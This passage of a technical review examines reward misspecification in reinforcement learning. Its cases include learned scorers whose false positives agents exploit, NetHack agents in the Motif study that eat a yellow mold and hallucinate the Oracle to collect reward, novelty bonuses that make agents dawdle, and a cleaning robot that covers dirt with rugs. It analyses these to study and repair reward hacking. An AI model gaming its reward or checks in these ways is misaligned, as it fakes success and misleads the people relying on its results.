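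In Crafter, about 98% of the held-out examples that the learned scorers accepted were correct, yet agents trained with these scorers did worse than agents trained without them. The held-out examples came from the same sort of data as the scorers' training examples, while a learning agent does many things that no expert would.

### False positives against false negatives

To test whether false negatives or false positives harm agents more, Huang and colleagues built scorers that read the game's internal state, which let them control the errors. In one experiment, the false negative scorer removed the reward from x% of the subgoals. The false positive scorer kept every subgoal reward and added a single reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. Agents did worse with the false positives.

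This comparison favours the false negatives, because a map usually has many more locations than subgoals. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals, setting x to 20 would remove two genuine rewards and add 200 false ones. If each genuine reward was worth 1, the rewards removed would total 2 and the rewards added would total 20.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and most of them received a novelty bonus to help. One faulty scorer gave small rewards for coming near a subgoal. Another rewarded agents for reaching the subgoals in any order.

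| Rewards added to PPO | Area under the reward curve | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Perfect scorer | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and perfect scorer | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards near subgoals | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

A larger area means that the agent collected reward sooner. The scorer that ignored order harmed performance the most. Its agents kept returning for the reward attached to the last instruction, walking to the door, although they didn't have the key to open it. The added rewards led the agents into this habit, and the novelty bonus didn't break it, although completing every step would have earned them more even with the added rewards counted.

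Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as having a scorer that misses everything. On that reading, a scorer that never responds is better than one that often responds wrongly, but only because the novelty bonus was enough to find the exit. Without the bonus, PPO failed completely with no scorer and always succeeded with a perfect one, so an agent with no other guidance fails if its scorer misses every success.

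Recent models that score robots overrate some failures and underrate some successes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave full marks to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave only two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. The paper considers both errors serious because the first reinforces the wrong behaviour and the second weakens the signal for the right one.

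Designers who track only the overall success rate can also miss a rise in false positives. In *CriticHack* (2026), robot policies trained on a visual reward succeeded at their task more often as training went on, but one kind of failure also became more common. The researchers measured both trends from the simulator's own records.

### The theoretical case against false positives

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that false positives do more harm. It uses a framework by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan in which the agent receives a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return V*(s) that it could still get from state s. The agent plans over a shorter horizon and relies on the guess for the rest. The argument has five steps:

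1. A scorer's rewards can serve as the heuristic. This assumes that an agent that has fulfilled an instruction is in one of a definite set of states.
2. A false positive makes the heuristic too high. The task pays 1 at the end, so V* depends on how many steps remain. If the scorer credits the agent with an instruction that it hasn't carried out, the agent must go back and do it. With γ = 0.95, a scorer that implies 10 remaining steps when there are really 30 gives h = 0.60, while V* is only 0.21.
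3. A heuristic is *pessimistic* if in every state some action satisfies r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s), taking the average over next states. A single overestimate breaks this condition, unless the states that follow are overestimated too.
4. Apart from the error due to imperfect training, the return that the agent loses by relying on h is at most a constant times B₁ + B₂. B₁ adds up how far h falls below V* along the best policy's path. B₂ adds up how far h exceeds the best return in the modified task along the learned policy's path. If h is pessimistic, B₂ is never above zero.
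5. If h is too high in some states, the learned policy may seek them out, which makes B₂ larger and may lead the policy to still more overrated states.

The third step requires more than a heuristic that never overestimates. Suppose a state 10 steps from the goal has a correct heuristic of 0.60, but the scorer gives zero to every state that can follow. None of these values is too high, but the heuristic isn't pessimistic, because r + γh(s′) is zero, which is less than 0.60. False negatives can therefore break the condition as well. Huang and colleagues' heuristic generally breaks the condition even with a perfect scorer, because the heuristic is zero except in states that complete an instruction.

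They also say that false negatives leave the upper bound unchanged, but a heuristic that is too low increases B₁. And a higher upper bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss is higher. The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, though its fifth step is plausible and agrees with the experiments. An agent that maximises reward returns to places where the scorer gives too much reward, so it meets false positives more and more often, whereas a missing reward doesn't attract the agent in this way.

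### A stricter reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, for "binary mutual information", that reduces false positives at the risk of more false negatives. It replaces the running similarity score with a single payment for each instruction:

reward = max(1 − p, 0) if the similarity reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the scorer marked that instruction as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 30% of steps, the reward for that instruction is 0.7, compared with 0.99 if it did so on 1% of steps. An instruction marked as fulfilled too often is probably being marked wrongly.

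The threshold comes from a set of correct examples and is meant to accept at least 90% of them. The published pseudocode sets it at the 90th percentile of their scores, which would accept only about 10% of the examples. The scorers accepted 95% or more of the correct test examples, so the experiments probably used a lower threshold.

The table compares BiMI with the original scorers and with DEIR, a novelty bonus. The score combines the success rates on separate subtasks, so the MiniGrid figures are not the share of sequences the agent completed.

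| Rewards added to PPO | MiniGrid | Montezuma's Revenge | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 0.151 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 17.3 | 0.176 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 37.5 | 0.162 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 57.7 | 0.267 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 19.4 | 0.150 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 30.9 | 0.178 | 11.8 |
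| ELLM- with BiMI | 33.6 | 0.156 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 56.2 | 0.279 | 13.1 |

In MiniGrid, the original scorers lowered performance. Adding Pixl2R to the novelty bonus reduced the score from 55.5 to 17.3. BiMI reversed this loss completely, but the best combination scored only 2.2 points higher than the novelty bonus alone, which is about the size of the reported uncertainty. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the instructions added anything to the novelty bonus.

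The combination was clearly better than novelty alone in only one of the three environments, Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, every agent with a scorer did worse than plain PPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed instructions, which didn't cover emergencies such as zombie attacks. BiMI's discount for frequent instructions also backfired, because it reduced the reward for drinking, which an agent in Crafter must do repeatedly to survive.

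Raising the threshold is also simple for other kinds of scorer. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The model answered "yes" too often when asked for a yes or no, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This sharply reduced false positives in a check of 40 hand-labelled attempts. A threshold can't remove errors that the scorer makes with high confidence, and training against the scorer for long enough will push an agent towards those errors. Combining several scorers or penalising uncertain scores is meant to reduce this problem.

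### Advantage mistaken for reward

A preference-learned reward can also go wrong because the training method misrepresents how people judge trajectories. Researchers usually assume that people compare the rewards collected within two short clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people are more likely to compare how good the decisions were. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows an agent taking two steps towards the goal while another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first.

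If people judge decisions, the scorer learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is the return the agent loses by taking action a instead of the best action. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. The training program still treats it as a reward and adds it up over the episode.

Mistaking an exact advantage function for a reward function is harmless, because it is equivalent to adding the ideal potential-based bonus, whose potential is V*, to the true reward. In 100 grid-worlds, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was approximated from 100,000 simulated preferences.

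A learned advantage has errors, however, and its highest value in a state may be slightly above or below zero. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't correct an error that is the same on every step, because it adds the same amount to both totals. To see the effect, imagine an agent that is 10 steps from a goal and next to some lava. Every step costs 1, stepping into the lava costs 20 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. The table shows the total reward for three choices when the learned advantage is exact, and when it is 1.5 too high or too low on every step:

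| Choice | Exact | 1.5 too high | 1.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Push against a wall for ever | −1 per step | +0.5 per step | −2.5 per step |
| Step into the lava | −10 | −8.5 | −11.5 |

If the values are too high, the agent does best by never finishing. If they are too low, it does best by stepping into the lava, because each extra step on the way to the goal subtracts 1.5 from its total reward. An agent that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state would walk to the goal in all three cases.

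Knox and colleagues describe this using loops, paths that return to their starting state. If at least one loop has a positive total, the best policy under the learned reward never ends the episode. If every loop has a negative total, that policy always ends it. They tested this on 90 very small grid-worlds with various amounts of preference data, for a total of 1,080 runs. In 1,005 runs, treating the advantage as a reward performed the same as choosing the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the direction predicted from the loop totals. The prediction came from an analysis of 90 small grid-worlds, apparently the same ones, so this is not an independent test.

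The error matters for MiniGrid because its tasks end when the agent succeeds. In the 8×8 DoorKey task, a scorer that gives 0.01 too much reward per step adds 6.4 to an episode that runs to the 640-step limit, ignoring discounting, while finishing earns at most 1. This is reward flooding again, but the extra reward comes from the scorer's error instead of a hand-written reward function.

A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the end of the episode, with the agent staying in the final state and receiving zero reward. This gives the scorer a fixed point for comparison. Across 30 grid-worlds, it moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Subtracting the highest value in each state would remove the error completely, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if the preferences actually reflected the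 rewards in the clips.

A program generated all of these preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) collected preferences from people, some of whom the researchers had trained to judge clips by the quality of the decisions. The usual method still used that group's preferences to recover rewards that led to good behaviour, and the paper suggests that this may be because the advantage function is harmless.

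### The agent that hallucinated its goal

An agent trained with a learned scorer can also exploit another part of the training reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game of exploring a randomly generated dungeon. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of the game's on-screen messages, such as "The door opens.", and trained a scorer on its preferences. The agents received no reward from the scorer for low-scoring messages, and less each time a message was repeated within an episode.

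In one task, the environment gave the agent a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents that received both this reward and the scorer's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. (*AI Finds A Way*, which retells the story, gives 40%.) But when the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that the agents hardly ever left the first level.

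The agents had learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until they met a monster called a yellow mold. They killed it and ate its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate, so monsters appear as other characters. They then approached another monster without attacking it. If they survived until that monster happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success and gave the reward of 50.

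The fault was in the environment's own check, which tested the neighbouring character's appearance rather than its identity. The learned scorer rewarded messages and did not determine whether the agent had found the Oracle. It made the agent good enough at surviving to discover the trick, which agents trained on the environment's reward alone never did. As with the bucket in the tomato world, a second copy of the check that used the monster's real identity would have reported a failure.

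Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to bad behaviour together. The term fits what they observed, but the loophole existed before they added the scorer. The agent trained on the environment's reward alone behaved acceptably only because it wasn't skilled enough to find the loophole.

When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The new prompt avoided the trick in that experiment but didn't fix the faulty check, so later agents could still exploit it. They also tried a version of the task in which success didn't count while the agent was hallucinating. Agents trained with the scorer still made good progress but succeeded less often.

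## Novelty bonuses that compete with the task

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching states that are unfamiliar or hard to predict. It needs no list of subgoals or written instructions, so the same code can run in DoorKey, an Atari game or a robot simulation. The designer multiplies the bonus by a coefficient and adds it to the task reward. The agent earns the bonus for exploring whether or not exploring helps with the task, so the bonus can compete with the task.

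### Four bonuses and their formulas

- **Count-based bonus**: 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.
- **Curiosity**: ‖p(s, a) − φ(s′)‖². A network p predicts φ(s′), a list of features of the next state, from the current state and action. The bonus is the squared error of the prediction.
- **Random network distillation (RND)**: ‖p(s′) − f(s′)‖². Here f is a network with fixed random weights, and p is a second network that learns to copy its output. The error is large for states on which p has had little practice.
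- **Policy entropy**: −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions. With six actions, this measure of randomness runs from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to log 6, or 1.79, when all are equally likely.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit to a state, whatever the state is like, as long as the count covers the whole of training. Forbes and colleagues use a variant, α/n(s), in which n(s) counts visits within the current episode. Because this count resets every episode, the bonus never fades over the course of training.

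A curiosity bonus fades only where the agent can predict the next state. If a light is on (1) or off (0) at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem because Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting a television with random images into a simulated maze, where the agent stayed to watch it. The problem also arises by accident. Forbes and colleagues note that a programmer training an agent to play Pokémon ran into a version of it because the game's bushes are visually noisy.

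In MiniGrid, the layout often changes between episodes and the agent sees only part of it. A predictor that receives only the current view therefore can't predict what the agent will see after turning left. An agent could probably keep earning some curiosity bonus by turning on the spot, even though nothing in MiniGrid moves at random by default.

RND largely avoids the television problem, since f always gives the same output for the same image and p can eventually learn it. But Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that a television with endless new channels would defeat this kind of bonus. The RND bonus also fades unevenly. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that RND agents lingered beside deadly hazards, a behaviour they called "dancing with skulls". Moments beside a hazard are rare, so p gets little training on them and the bonus there is among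 the last to disappear.

An agent can keep earning a policy-entropy bonus indefinitely, because the bonus depends on the agent's policy and not on the world. Lidayan and colleagues tested a related bonus in a world with 100 levers, one of which earned 10 per pull. They added ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls to the reward. An agent that always pulls the rewarded lever earns 10 per step and no bonus. One that cycles through that lever and nine others averages 1 per step from the lever and about 23 from the bonus (using natural logarithms). The trained agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and others. This is specification gaming by any of the tests above, and more training would not fix it.

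### When it pays to dawdle

Even a modest bonus can make an agent slow. Forbes and colleagues consider an agent in DoorKey that could wait for t steps before carrying on towards a goal worth 1. If it has visited its current cell n times in the episode, waiting is better when

1 − γᵗ < α/(n + 1) + γα/(n + 2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹α/(n + t)

The left-hand side is the return lost by reaching the goal later, and the right-hand side is the bonus for standing still. The comparison is rough because it leaves out bonuses the agent could still earn elsewhere. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting one step loses 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, so the agent should never wait. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the loss falls to 0.005 and the bonus on a newly entered cell is 0.01, so the agent should waste about two steps on every new cell.

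Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem offers no direct way out, since their potential depends only on the state, while novelty depends on everything the agent has done. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended it to potentials that depend on the agent's history. The bonuses still telescope, and from step t to the end of the episode at step N they add up to

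γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

The best policy stays the same if the agent's action at step t can't change the expected value of this difference.

Any bonus F_t already has nearly the right form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end. Then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is potential-based shaping with Φ_t = −U_t. Only the condition on actions fails, because the agent's choices affect how much bonus it will collect. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) repairs this on the last step, where it replaces the bonus with a penalty:

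−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The bonuses in every episode then have a discounted total of zero. At any point in the episode, the net amount still to be subtracted depends only on the bonuses the agent has already collected, so no later action can change it. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. Bonuses based on counts, curiosity and RND meet this requirement, but empowerment, a bonus for being able to influence future states, generally doesn't.

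Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. In the version that Forbes and colleagues tested, this happens D steps after the agent receives the bonus, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 10 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 leads to a later deduction of about 0.11. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM.

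An agent with perfect foresight would ignore bonuses that it has to repay, so both methods rely on the agent following them for a while before it learns that they have no net value. A long delay makes the repayment harder to learn, but it also produces a large penalty at the end. If the discount factor γ is 0.995 and an agent collects 0.002 on each of 600 steps, it must repay more than 7 on the last step, which may be the step on which it earns 1 for reaching the goal. The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM reduce this problem by first subtracting the average bonus, so that the penalty is close to zero on average.

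### Shorter routes in DoorKey and Cliff Walking

Forbes and colleagues trained PPO on the 8×8 DoorKey for 10 million steps with the episodic count bonus. The table shows the average steps per episode at the end of training. "Fails" means nearly every episode ran to the 640-step limit.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | fails | fails |
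| Count | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | fails | fails |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay 10, not normalised | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 1, not normalised | 36.2 | fails | 35.7 |

The plain count bonus produced dawdling in the two settings where the inequality predicts it, and hardly any in the first setting. The dawdling agents reached the goal reliably, but dawdling earned them more training reward than hurrying, so they were gaming the reward. The normalised PBIM agents took about 51 steps because they had not finished learning. This was not gaming, since dawdling earns nothing extra under PBIM. The figures seem to come from one training run per setting, with 16 copies of the world in parallel, so small differences between rows mean little.

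In Cliff Walking, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal and gets a reward of -1 per step. The shortest route takes 13 steps. A simple Q-learning agent found it in about 500 episodes. With an RND bonus, the agent needed about 4,000 episodes to get similar rewards, and it still took a longer route at the end. Agents with GRM and a delay of one step consistently found the shortest route. Forbes and colleagues call the RND result a textbook example of the noisy-television problem, which is not quite right because nothing in this world was random. They had multiplied the bonus by 1,000 and slowed the predictor's learning so that the bonus would not disappear. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a persistent bonus, but not how often an ordinary RND bonus persists.

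### Five maps and three bonuses

Most studies of novelty bonuses use tasks that an agent can't learn without one, so there is no ordinary behaviour to compare against. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mostly chose MiniGrid maps that PPO can learn without a bonus. They trained agents with no bonus, with a count, entropy or curiosity bonus, and with each bonus under GRM. They ran each combination ten times on each map and tuned the bonus coefficient by hand.

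| Map | No bonus | Plain bonus | Bonus with GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 8 of 10 runs learned it | Counts learned fastest, then curiosity; entropy learned in 8 of 10 | Slower than the plain bonuses |
| Empty-16×16 | Learned | Slightly faster, except curiosity | Similar or better returns |
| FourRooms | Learned in part | Lower average return for all three | Lower for counts and curiosity, but not for entropy |
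| RedBlueDoors | 8 of 10 | Counts and curiosity 10 of 10; entropy settled on a poor policy | Curiosity 10 of 10; counts and entropy 7 of 10 |
| DoorKey-16×16 | 0 of 10 | Counts 4 of 10; others none | Counts 6 of 10; others none |

On the largest map, the count bonus clearly helped, since half of the 20 runs with it succeeded and none of the ten runs without it did. The difference between four and six successes is much weaker evidence that GRM had an effect. If GRM made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about two-thirds of the time.

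It is unclear how long the agents trained. The paper reports 20.48 million steps, but its settings (1,000 batches of 128 steps from 16 copies of the world) multiply to 2.05 million, and it mentions 2 million elsewhere. If the lower figure is right, these agents trained for about as many steps as those of Wang and colleagues, so longer training would not explain why the unaided ones did so much better on the 8×8 DoorKey.

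Villalobos-Arias and colleagues regard FourRooms as a case of reward hacking, in which the bonus distracted agents from the goal. Recordings partly support this, since the curiosity agents spent much of their time exploring the starting room and its neighbours. But the explanation doesn't fit the entropy bonus. Its coefficient on this map was 0.00001, so even a completely random agent would collect a discounted total of less than 0.002, while reaching the goal earns hundreds of times more. The coefficient was ten times smaller on RedBlueDoors, yet the entropy agents did badly there too. Unless the program rescaled the bonus, these agents could not have gained by neglecting the task, so either the bonus disturbed learning in some other way or the runs were unlucky.

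### Different from the baseline is not the same as worse

To measure how much a bonus changes behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten layouts and counted its visits to each cell. Their *policy divergence* compares these counts, S, with the counts S′ of an agent trained without a bonus:

divergence = (1/5000) × Σ |S(i, j) − S′(i, j)|

The sum runs over all cells. The result is 0 if the two agents spend their time in the same places and 2 if they share no cell.

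| Bonus | DoorKey-8×8 | Empty-16×16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A high divergence is not evidence of gaming. On Empty-16×16 the agent starts in the top left corner facing right, and the goal is at the bottom right. One agent might walk along the top wall and then down, while another walks down and then along the bottom. Their divergence would be close to 2, although the second route takes only one extra turn. The unaided agents also sometimes took the slower route on this map and never settled on an efficient one in RedBlueDoors, so an agent that learned the best route would diverge from them. For example,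 the entropy agents on Empty-16×16 had a divergence of 0.77 and took a route that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe as almost perfect.

The measure also lacks a baseline, since two unaided agents with different random seeds would differ somewhat and the paper doesn't report by how much. It records only positions, so it can't distinguish an agent that juggles the key from one that stands still beside it. GRM guarantees only that the best policies stay the same. Half-trained agents can still differ, so the rises in divergence under GRM don't contradict the theory.

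### Why repayment fails in long episodes

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same repairs in Montezuma's Revenge. PBIM agents never scored a point. An episode there can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus from the first step grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹ before PBIM subtracts it at the end. These penalties were so large that the agents almost immediately settled on standing still. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but even then its agents scored significantly less than agents with a plain RND bonus.

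A third fix, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), gradually reduces the bonus's coefficient to zero, here by the middle of training. Agents trained this way did well early on, but got rapidly worse as the bonus ran out and never recovered. A guarantee about the best policy doesn't help much if the agent can't get near that policy without the bonus.

The proposed alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would reverse the task's own verdict on an action. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. V_E and V_I are the returns it expects from the current state, and Q_E and Q_I are the returns it expects after a particular action. The program then adds a correction to the bonus:

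- If Q_E < V_E, the correction is min(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − Q_I − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number.
- Otherwise, it is max(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − Q_I).

Suppose V_E = 0.5 and V_I = 0.2, for a total of 0.7. An action with Q_E = 0.4 and Q_I = 0.5 is worse than usual for the task but has a total of 0.9, so the correction subtracts just over 0.2 to bring the total below 0.7. An action with Q_E = 0.6 and Q_I = 0.05 is better than usual for the task but has a total of 0.65, so the correction adds 0.05 to bring the total up to 0.7.

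ADOPS can thus let some actions keep a lasting advantage in bonus, which no potential-based method allows. This matters most before the first success, when all the task estimates are zero. The second rule then applies to every action, so an action that leads somewhere new keeps its extra bonus. But the proof assumes accurate estimates, and an untrained agent's estimates are poor. Even a small error in Q_E can make ADOPS apply the wrong rule. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version called ADOPES, which phases the correction in during training.

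All three versions had higher average scores than plain RND and clearly beat the older repairs. Only ADOPES beat RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence given that three versions were tested. Halving the initial coefficient made ADOPES learn faster, so the plain RND agents might have improved with a smaller bonus too.

### A condition on what the agent has learned

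Lidayan and colleagues model the problem as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. In this model, a novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching a state of greater knowledge. They object to PBIM's subtraction of these bonuses at the end of each episode, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

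Their alternative pays γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h and h′ are the agent's history before and after a step. They proved that this bonus eventually stops distorting the best policy if φ has an upper limit and never falls during training. Over an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺφ(end) − φ(start), and the agent can influence only the first term. Because φ is bounded and never falls, for any ε there is a time after which its total further rise is less than ε, and from then on the agent can gain less than ε by chasing the bonus.

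The number of different levers tried is a potential of this kind. In the 100-lever world, a bonus based on it made agents try more levers than agents with no bonus did, and they still settled on the right one. A curiosity network's error doesn't qualify, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential based on how badly a fixed model predicts the current state. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases, which watching a noisy television can't keep raising.

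They also tested the idea in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step until it gets out. PPO agents that received a bonus for their distance from the bottom learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Agents whose bonus used the furthest distance reached so far as the potential learned to reach the goal sooner than agents without a bonus.

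The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, which MiniGrid episodes don't. Suppose φ has settled at 20 in LavaGap and γ = 0.99. Each further step then gives a reward of 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2, and 100 such steps add up to a penalty of about 12.7 after discounting. An agent could avoid that penalty by stepping into the lava, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The remedy is to apply the penalty for the remaining steps when an episode ends early, as Lidayan and colleagues did in Mountain Car.

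### Gaming or slow learning

Wang and colleagues later tried other coefficients for the RND agents that had done so badly on DoorKey at 0.1. With ten runs per setting, the success rates were:

| Task | No bonus | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

On the 8×8 map, agents failed with or without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain their failure. They most likely found the goal too rarely to learn from it. On the 5×5 map, agents without a bonus solved the task almost perfectly, so the goal is easy to find by chance, and the larger bonuses must have interfered with learning to return to it.

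Whether the interference was gaming depends on the size of the bonus late in training. With γ = 0.99 and this map's default limit of 250 steps (ten per cell), finishing in ten steps is worth about 0.87. If every step earned the same bonus, wandering until time ran out would be better once the bonus exceeded about 0.011 per step. For that to happen, the predictor's error would have to stay above 0.11 with a bonus coefficient of 0.1, or above 1.1 with a coefficient of 0.01. The predictor should learn the map's few states quickly, but many implementations rescale the error, which can keep the bonus large.

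Alternatively, the agents may still have been learning. The bonus for each state changes as the predictor improves, so the agent's estimates are always somewhat out of date, and at a high coefficient these errors could outweigh the task reward. As the bonus fades, wandering may also go from being the best policy at episode 500 to being a mistake by episode 3,000. An average over the last 100 episodes would look the same in either case. An experimenter could tell the two apart by freezing the predictor at the end of training and comparing the agent's total reward with that of a scripted solution.

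## Penalties, constraints and uncertainty as repairs for a faulty reward

Stopping training early limits the damage that a faulty reward can do, and rewriting the reward removes the fault. A designer can also keep the faulty reward and add a penalty, a constraint or a measure of doubt. Each of these repairs depends on something the designer must already have:

| Repair | What the designer needs |
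|---|---|
| Penalising known exploits | A list of the exploits and a way to detect them |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | A policy that already does the task tolerably well |
| Inverse reward design | A range of possible goals that includes the right one, and a training world where the written reward works |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | Estimates of uncertainty that are high wherever the reward is wrong |

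### A robot that covers the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty on known exploits. A cleaning robot moves around a 5×5 grid that contains four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up the dirt in its cell, carrying only one unit at a time, and it empties itself by vacuuming while on the bin. It can also cover dirt with a rug.

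A cheap sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered by a rug. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The agent trains on a proxy reward equal to the change in this count, so it earns 1 for each patch it covers or picks up. The true reward is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin.

Osei first ran two scripted policies on 20 random layouts for 40 steps each. One covered all the dirt and finished with an average count of 24.0 and no deliveries, while the other carried the dirt to the bin and finished with a count of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. The two policies therefore score almost the same on the proxy. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, covering scores slightly higher because the robot skips the trips to the bin.

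The penalty uses a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The training reward is

change in sensor count + shaping bonus − 2 × cost

where the shaping bonus is potential-based and guides the robot towards the next patch or the bin. A constrained method would instead set a limit on the total cost and raise the multiplier until the agent kept to it, but Osei fixed the multiplier at 2.

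### An identity that gives away the true reward

Over any episode, the totals satisfy

proxy = true + cost

Osei proves this by considering what can happen to each patch of dirt:

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

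The identity holds in every row, so it also holds for the sum. The identity depends on the rules of this world. If the robot could vacuum up dirt it had already covered and deliver it, that patch would add 1 to all three totals and the identity would fail.

If we ignore shaping and discounting, the penalised agent maximises proxy − 2 × cost, which equals true − cost. With a multiplier of 1, it would maximise the true reward. Osei emphasises that the agent never receives the true reward in training, but it does receive the proxy and the cost, and the difference between them is the true reward. A designer who can detect every covered patch and every undelivered load could simply reward deliveries. The penalty is more useful when exploits are easier to detect than success.

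The identity also implies that if the designer can keep the cost at or below some limit K, the true reward is at least proxy − K. This guarantee limits the gap between the two rewards but does not ensure that the robot cleans well, since a robot that stands still satisfies it with both rewards at zero. Osei did not train an agent with such a limit, but suggests enforcing it by blocking actions or ending the episode early. Ending the episode while the robot is carrying dirt, however, creates the cost that the designer wants to avoid.

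### Two deliveries out of four

| | Trained on the proxy | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost reported | 2 | 1 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |

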